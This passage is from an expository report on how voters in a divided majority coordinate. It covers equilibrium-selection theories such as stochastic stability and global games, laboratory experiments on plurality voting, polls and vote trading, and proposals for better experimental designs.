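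Newton also describes a partial answer by Eric van Damme and Jörgen Weibull. In their model, people can make an effort to avoid mistakes, and under certain conditions the error rates stay similar enough to restore Young's results. This makes the errors less arbitrary, but the answer still rests on an assumption about behaviour over many rounds.

Those rounds may take an extremely long time. If each mistake has a one in a hundred chance, any particular set of nine mistakes has a one in 10¹⁸ chance. There are many such sets, but a real committee would still probably dissolve long before its members made enough mistakes to leave *B*. For people who vote only a few times, the equilibrium they start in matters far more than the stochastically stable one.

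### Reaching one equilibrium through doubt

Van Damme and Carlsson's theory of global games, published in 1993, selects the risk-dominant equilibrium by adding slight uncertainty about the payoffs. It does not require players to make mistakes or play repeatedly. As Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001) summarise it in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, two players each receive a slightly inaccurate signal of the payoffs and repeatedly delete strictly dominated choices.

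The *b*-voter and *c*-voter whose favourite is *a* illustrate the reasoning. If both switch to *a*, each gets 1. A voter who switches alone gets 0, while one who stays gets *v* if the other switches and *v*/2 if neither does. Suppose *v* is the same for both, but each has only a close estimate of it, and they allow some chance that it lies above 1 or below 0.

If *v* were above 1, staying would be better whatever the other voter did. A voter whose estimate is just below 1 thinks there is roughly an even chance that the other's estimate is above 1, in which case the other will stay. If the other switches with probability *q*, switching is worth *q* to her and staying is worth about (1 + *q*)/2. Since *q* is at most about one half, staying is better by at least about a quarter, so she stays too. A voter with a slightly lower estimate can now reason in the same way about her. The argument continues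 downwards until an even chance of the other switching makes both choices equally good:

*1/2 = (v + v/2)/2,* or *v = 2/3*.

The same reasoning starts below 0, where switching is always better, and works upwards to 2/3. So both voters switch if *v* is clearly below 2/3 and stay if it is clearly above. At *v* = 0.9, they stay with their second choices, and the candidate they both like best gets no votes.

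This gives the two voters a reason to expect each other's choices in a single vote. But they must share an understanding of how their estimates can go wrong, and they must also think it possible that *a* isn't their favourite, since a value of *v* above 1 means that it isn't. The example also treats the other two voters' ballots as fixed.

For two players with two options each, most evolutionary models also select the risk-dominant equilibrium, though Burdzy and colleagues note that Kandori, Mailath and Rob's process may take an extremely long time to do so. With more players, the two approaches can disagree, as the four-person committee shows. Almost every election has more than two voters, so agreement in two-player, two-option games is weak support for using either approach to predict a vote.

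### The case for not choosing

Bernheim argues that even a method that always left only one equilibrium would be a "psychological hypothesis" about what people expect. It would describe real behaviour only if people already found that equilibrium obvious. *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* contrasts Bernheim and Pearce's criticism of Nash equilibrium, that it rules out perfectly rational behaviour, with the criticism behind refinements, that it allows too much.

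On the sceptical view, a theorist should report every outcome that reasonable voters could produce. If "reasonable" means avoiding dominated ballots, the unanimous election has one outcome, *a*. In the referendum, anything from no issues to all three may pass. In the divided election, any of the three candidates may win. Such a list is useful to a committee that wants to know whether a vote could go badly, but much less useful to someone who has to predict the winner. Bernheim acknowledges that so many possible outcomes are a serious practical limitation, and he considers refinements of his own, which he presents as assumptions about what is plausible.

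A committee that doesn't like the range of outcomes could change the voting rule instead. Suppose the divided election used an instant runoff, in which voters rank the candidates, the candidate with the fewest first choices drops out, and those ballots pass to the next choice. If all six majority voters rank *c* last, *c* can't win, because at most five ballots put *c* first, and if *c* reaches the final count, the other finalist has the majority's six votes. The majority voters don't have to agree on *a* or *b*, or guess how the others will rank those two.

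The new rule doesn't remove all the guessing. If everyone ranks the candidates truthfully, *a* and *b* tie for last place, and a lottery decides which of them drops out and which goes on to beat *c*. One of the three *c*-supporters who prefer *a* to *b* could make *a* win for certain by ranking *a* first. Whether she should depends on how she expects the others to vote. In the unanimous election, all three voters ranking *b* first is still an equilibrium under an instant runoff, so the committee would still rely on them to avoid dominated ballots.

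## What people do when they vote once

Experiments can show fairly directly whether a committee can rely on its members to avoid dominated ballots. Researchers pay people according to who wins, so that everyone's preferences are known, and then count the ballots. It is harder to learn how people choose among undominated ballots when they vote only once, because nearly all of these experiments repeat the same election many times.

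### A divided majority of strangers

The best-studied case is very close to the divided election. Robert Forsythe, Roger Myerson, Thomas Rietz and Robert Weber published a first version in 1993. Fourteen people vote by plurality, and their payoffs in dollars depend on the winner (the candidates have this report's usual names):

| Number of voters | If *a* wins | If *b* wins | If *c* wins |
|---|---|---|---|
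| 4 | 1.20 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.40 |

On the scale used earlier, a majority voter's second choice is worth *v* = 0.7. Each session had 28 people and 24 rounds. Before every round, the experimenters shuffled everyone into two new groups and assigned new preferences, so nobody could build a history with particular allies.

In the session without polls, *c* won 42 of the 48 elections, and *a* and *b* won three each. Kuzmics and Rodenburger (2020), in *A case of evolutionarily stable attainable equilibrium*, re-examined the individual ballots. Only about 3 per cent were dominated, which is good evidence that people avoid such ballots without training. Of the majority's undominated ballots, 57 per cent went to the voter's favourite and 43 per cent to the second choice. If the eight majority voters vote independently at those rates and the other six voters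 all choose *c*, *c* should win about 82 per cent of the time, not far from the 88 per cent observed.

These voters were neither simply honest nor coordinated. Although *a* always came first on the ballot paper, this didn't help them coordinate, and only 51 per cent of the majority's undominated ballots went to *a*. That share rose from 46 per cent in the first twelve rounds to 56 per cent in the last twelve, which may be the start of a convention or just chance.

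Kuzmics and Rodenburger compare the ballots with an equilibrium in which voters in matching positions behave alike. With these payoffs, each majority voter would vote for her favourite 66 per cent of the time. The ballots are inconsistent with that figure, and a coin toss fits them better. The equilibrium fits if voters value their second choice at about 0.87 instead of 0.7, either because they dislike risk or because they treat coordination as a challenge in itself. That is a reasonable guess about the subjects, but Kuzmics and Rodenburger chose the number to match the ballots.

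The data are much less informative about trembles. In 288 ballots, *c*'s supporters voted for *a* four times and for *b* twice. The finer arguments from rare mistakes depend on which of these errors is more common, and six errors are too few to determine that.

Majority voters chose their favourites 58 per cent of the time in the first half of the session and 55 per cent in the second. The difference is well within chance, so there is little sign that experience changed how they voted. The session is therefore about as close as a repeated experiment can come to evidence on a one-shot vote, although it is a single session and the same 28 people cast all the ballots.

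### The same people again

The important change in Forsythe and colleagues' 1996 experiment was that groups of 14 stayed together for eight elections, with the same preferences throughout, before the experimenters reshuffled them. Each session had six such groups. The payoffs were slightly larger but similar in proportion, with *v* at 0.69.

Without polls, *c* won only 26 per cent of the plurality elections, counting a two-way tie as half a win. Nearly all its outright wins came early:

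| Election in the series | *c* won outright | *c* tied for first | *a* or *b* won |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Fourth to eighth (30 elections) | 0 | 7 | 23 |

Usually one majority candidate got ahead in an early election, and the rest of the majority then voted for that candidate. Learning theories predict this, and the 1993 session suggests that voters have to learn about particular people. Candidate *c* was still winning after twenty-four rounds among changing strangers, but two or three elections in a fixed group were often enough to stop *c* from winning.

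Even the first row contains less evidence about first votes than it seems to, because four of the six groups formed after their members had already voted eight or sixteen times in other groups. Only two of the 48 elections were the participants' first. Candidate *c* won one and a majority candidate won the other.

When groups stay fixed, people can also vote to influence later elections, which can make them look less rational than they are. In one group, several of *c*'s supporters voted for the weaker majority candidate in the fifth election, apparently to split the majority again. Some of that candidate's supporters, who had been backing the leader, then went back to their favourite, and the next two elections ended in ties between the leader and *c*. Voting for anyone but *c* is dominated for *c*'s supporters in a single election, but here it helped them later. One in eight of their ballots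 was dominated, compared with about one in 36 in 1993.

In another group, two supporters of the trailing majority candidate refused to switch, and the vote tied six times in a row. Either of them could have raised her expected payoff in the current election from 75 cents to $1.20 by switching. Perhaps they hoped the others would eventually give in, but that motive would make no sense in a vote held once.

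Results also varied with the voting rule. Without polls, *c* won 19 per cent of the elections under approval voting and 10 per cent under Borda. Each figure comes from one session. When the poll sessions are included, the difference between plurality and the other two rules falls just short of statistical significance.

### What a poll adds

In the second session of the 1993 experiment, everybody answered an unpaid, non-binding poll before each vote. The groups still changed every round.

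| Poll result | Elections | Won by *a* | Won by *b* | Won by *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* ahead of *b* | 24 | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| *b* ahead of *a* | 13 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| *a* and *b* level | 11 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

With the poll, *c* won 16 of 48 elections instead of 42. When the poll separated the two majority candidates, voters treated its leader as their joint candidate. When it didn't, they had the same problem as without a poll. This strongly supports the idea that the majority lacks only a shared signal, and it agrees with the model in *Pre-election polls as strategic coordination devices* (Andonie and Kuzmics, 2012). In that model, a divided majority that treats its two candidates alike loses to the minority, but there is always an equilibrium in which people answer a poll truthfully and a majority candidate probably wins.

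Most answers were truthful, but not all. About 70 per cent of majority voters named their favourite. Of *c*'s supporters, 18 per cent named *a* or *b*, which could help *c* by bringing *a* and *b* level. Kuzmics and Rodenburger predicted the majority's answers in this session using the value of 0.87 that they had fitted to the session without polls. They predicted 69 per cent for the favourite, 16 for the second choice and 16 for *c* or nobody, and the actual figures were 70, 14 and 16. The match is close, but the theory also allowed a second stable equilibrium, in which *c*'s supporters all name *a* or *b*, and this could be ruled out only from the data.

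Voters learned some of this behaviour during the session. Majority voters named their second choice in 20 per cent of poll answers in the first half and 8 per cent in the second. The 1996 sessions also suggest learning. With polls and fixed groups, *c* won six plurality elections outright, and five of those were the first or second in a series. People seem to need a little practice before they trust a poll, so the averages probably overstate how much one poll would help a group that votes once. Two of the groups learned to elect *a* and *b* alternately, which is fair but requires repeated elections.

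Polls may also affect who votes. If voting takes time or effort, supporters of the side that expects to win comfortably have less reason to vote, because their ballots are less likely to matter. *What makes voters turn out* (Agranov, Goeree and colleagues, 2017) found the opposite in the laboratory: the larger the lead people expected for their own side, the more likely they were to vote. Polls therefore produced more landslides. This result is hard to reconcile with the assumption, shared by nearly every refinement, that people weigh a ballot by the cases in which it is pivotal. However, the experiment concerns whether people vote, and they might still think about close races when deciding whom to vote for.

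### Sophisticated voters and rules of thumb

After their experiments with Farquharson's method and Niemi and Frank's, Felsenthal and colleagues proposed a third method. In their model, people whose favourite is a Condorcet winner stick with that candidate, and under certain conditions those who rank the candidate second join them. If there is only one Condorcet winner, that candidate should then always win, which means *a* in the divided election. The Iowa elections can't test this, because their two majority candidates tie in a two-way contest.

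Each subject in these bloc experiments cast the votes of a whole bloc. This removes the hardest part of the problem, which is getting people with the same preferences to act together without talking. In the Iowa experiments, people with the same preferences often voted differently from one another, and Forsythe and colleagues consider this a serious objection to any theory of blocs.

Perhaps people reason only a step or two ahead. In a "level-*k*" model, a level-0 voter follows a simple rule such as voting honestly, a level-1 voter gives the best reply to level-0 voters, and so on. Anna Bassi applied a model of this kind to votes under plurality, approval voting and Borda in 2015. Such a model does little to explain the 1993 election. If the others are honest, *c* leads by two votes and a majority voter can't change the winner, so a level-1 voter has no reason to desert her favourite. Something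 else must explain why 43 per cent did. The model would do better in the altered divided election, with four, two and five honest votes, where one step of reasoning is enough for *b*'s supporters to move to *a*.

How well people vote strategically may depend on how hard the calculations are. Karine Van der Straeten, Jean-François Laslier and colleagues tested this in *Strategic, Sincere, and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules* (2010). People, mostly in groups of 21, voted on five candidates placed along a line and earned more the closer the winner was to their own position. Each group voted in series of four elections, with the same rule throughout a series. Strategic theory predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting. It did poorly in two-round elections, where people seemed to use simple rules of thumb. Under the single transferable vote, people voted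 sincerely. The plurality result is less relevant to a first vote than it looks, because after the first election people had earlier results to go by.

Online experiments tell participants directly what result to expect. In *A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (2015), Maor Tal, Reshef Meir and Ya'akov Gal had individuals vote after seeing a large poll and small groups revise their votes in turn. Some participants didn't vote strategically. The largest share usually did when it would improve their immediate payoff, and otherwise fell back on a natural default. In *Modeling People's Voting Behavior with Poll Information* (2019), Roy Fairstein and colleagues compared several theories on data from hundreds of people. A simple rule predicted votes significantly better than the existing models, including those based on expected payoffs. The rule weighs how much a voter likes a candidate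 against the candidate's standing in the poll.

These results favour Meir's general view that voters rely on rough estimates, but they don't show where the estimates come from when there is no poll. A person who responds to a displayed vote count doesn't have to work out what other people are thinking, which is the step that needs justifying in a one-shot argument.

Tyszler and Schram, in *Information and Strategic Voting*, studied three-candidate plurality elections in which majority cycles could occur. They found that the amount of strategic voting also depended on what people knew about the others' preferences. A model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them, predicted the votes well. Myerson's proper equilibrium rests on a similar idea, but here the mistakes are common enough to measure.

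*Multicandidate Elections*, by Laurent Bouton, Micael Castanheira and Aniol Llorente-Saguer, tests the kind of uncertainty that Myatt emphasises. When voters knew how preferences were distributed, they coordinated heavily on one candidate, who nearly always won. When they were unsure, most voted sincerely. Uncertainty that makes an equilibrium easier to justify can therefore also make it worse for a divided majority. The first result seems at odds with the 1993 session, where everybody knew the preferences exactly and still failed to coordinate. Evidently, voters can know what others want without knowing how they will vote.

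Voters may coordinate successfully without reasoning well. *Runoff Elections in the Laboratory* compares plurality with a rule that holds a second round if nobody wins a majority. It reports that voters coordinated to a similar extent under both rules, even where honest voting was an equilibrium only under the runoff, and concludes that their wish to coordinate was partly irrational. The plurality results alone might have made the voters seem more calculating than they were.

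### Talking first

The best-known experiment on free discussion before a vote is *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011), by Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv. Groups of nine had to decide between two options, and each person had a private clue about which was correct. When people voted without discussion, the results differed significantly between simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity, roughly as equilibrium theory predicts. When they could chat first, most of the difference between the rules disappeared and the groups made better decisions. People generally shared their clues openly, even when their interests conflicted.

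This supports Farrell and Rabin's suspicion that talk works better than strict logic implies. It is less helpful for understanding the divided election, where the voters have no facts to pool and each half of the majority would like the other half to give way. The unpaid polls in Iowa are closer to that problem, and nearly always failed to help when they showed *a* and *b* tied.

### Buying and swapping votes

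Deals before a vote can make matters worse, even when everybody keeps them. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2014), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied a majority and a minority of known sizes who disagree about one decision. Only the individual knows how much she cares about the decision, and people can sell their votes for money.

If only the two party leaders may trade, the minority leader has to buy the decision from the majority leader. Suppose each leader's value for winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. In theory, the minority leader offers half of her value, so a sale happens only when her value is at least twice the other leader's, which is a quarter of the time. Trade raises the group's average payoff from 75 per cent of the best possible to 94 per cent.

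In an open market, by contrast, nearly everyone sells in equilibrium, and the voter on each side who values winning most competes to buy control of the decision. Suppose three majority voters each value winning at 0.6, while two minority voters value it at 0.9 and 0.1. If the minority voter with the value of 0.9 buys two votes, her side wins. The minority then gains 1.0 in total, whereas the majority would have gained 1.8.

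The experiments supported both predictions. Trading through leaders improved on ordinary majority voting, though the minority still won too rarely. In the open market the minority won too often, and people were worse off on average than they would have been without trade. Market prices started too high and fell with experience, so a group that traded only once might do worse still.

In these markets, unlike in the contracts of Grandi and colleagues, money can make up for losing the vote. Casella and colleagues also studied a decision between two options, where each owner of a vote has an obvious way to cast it. Their results are a reason for caution about letting people pay for votes, but they don't show whether contracts would remove bad equilibria.

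People can also swap votes on one issue for votes on another. In the three-issue referendum, if voter 1 gives voter 2 her vote on issue 2 in exchange for voter 2's vote on issue 1, both issues pass. Voters 1 and 2 then have what they want, so neither can gain by dealing with voter 3, and issue 3 still fails.

Casella and Palfrey (2017), in *Trading Votes for Votes*, tested such swaps in committees of five with two or three issues, where pairs of members could make binding exchanges of votes. In theory, trading stops when no pair can make a deal that immediately benefits both. About 96 per cent of the groups traded, and in each treatment at least two thirds ended in a position where no such deal remained. Yet trading changed the final decisions less than the theory predicted. Many swaps changed no result, and people collected votes on the issues they cared about most, perhaps as insurance.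 Their behaviour was clearly inconsistent with the idea that they looked ahead to where the trading would end.

### Separating reasoning from learning

Almost all these designs give people feedback. In the standard procedure for the three-candidate experiments, which Rietz (2008) describes in *Three-way Experimental Election Results*, subjects learn every candidate's vote total, the winner and their own payoffs after each election. From the second election on, a vote for *a* might come from reasoning about the game or from having just seen *a* do well, and the ballot looks the same either way. Averaging over all the rounds hides the few ballots cast before any feedback, which researchers could use to distinguish the two explanations.

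Experimenters repeat elections with the same people because recruiting a new group for each one is expensive. Estimating *c*'s chance of winning to within ten percentage points could take nearly 100 separate elections, which would require more than 1,300 subjects with 14 new people in each. The 1993 session produced 48 elections from 28 subjects.

A cheaper method would be to collect one ballot from each of about 400 majority voters and assign them to groups afterwards to settle the payments. This would work because people who vote simultaneously without talking can't respond to others in their group, so a ballot doesn't depend on which group it ends up in. Researchers could estimate the share who choose their favourite to within about five percentage points, then use it to calculate how often *c* would win, as for the 1993 session.

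Such an experiment should also ask people, before they vote, how they expect the others to vote, and pay them for accurate answers. A supporter of *b* who votes *b* may expect the majority to rally behind *b*, or to split and make her ballot useless, or to rally behind *a*, which she refuses to do. Her ballot is the same in each case, but it is a poor response to her expectations only in the last. Asking might make people think harder, so some subjects should vote without being asked.

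An experiment could measure learning by having other subjects vote repeatedly under three conditions. One set would get no results until the end, another would see results but change groups every time, and a third would see results and stay in the same groups. Any change in the first set must come from further thought or familiarity with the task. Comparing the first set with the second would show what people learn from results in general, and comparing the second with the third would show the effect of a shared history. The two Iowa experiments give some evidence that shared history has a large effect, but they took place in different sessions with slightly different payoffs.

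Even in the first round of a perfect experiment, adults have already voted in real elections, read polls and heard that they shouldn't waste their vote. An experimenter can give them unfamiliar candidates and allies they don't know, and can vary which candidate comes first on the ballot, but cannot remove the habits they bring.
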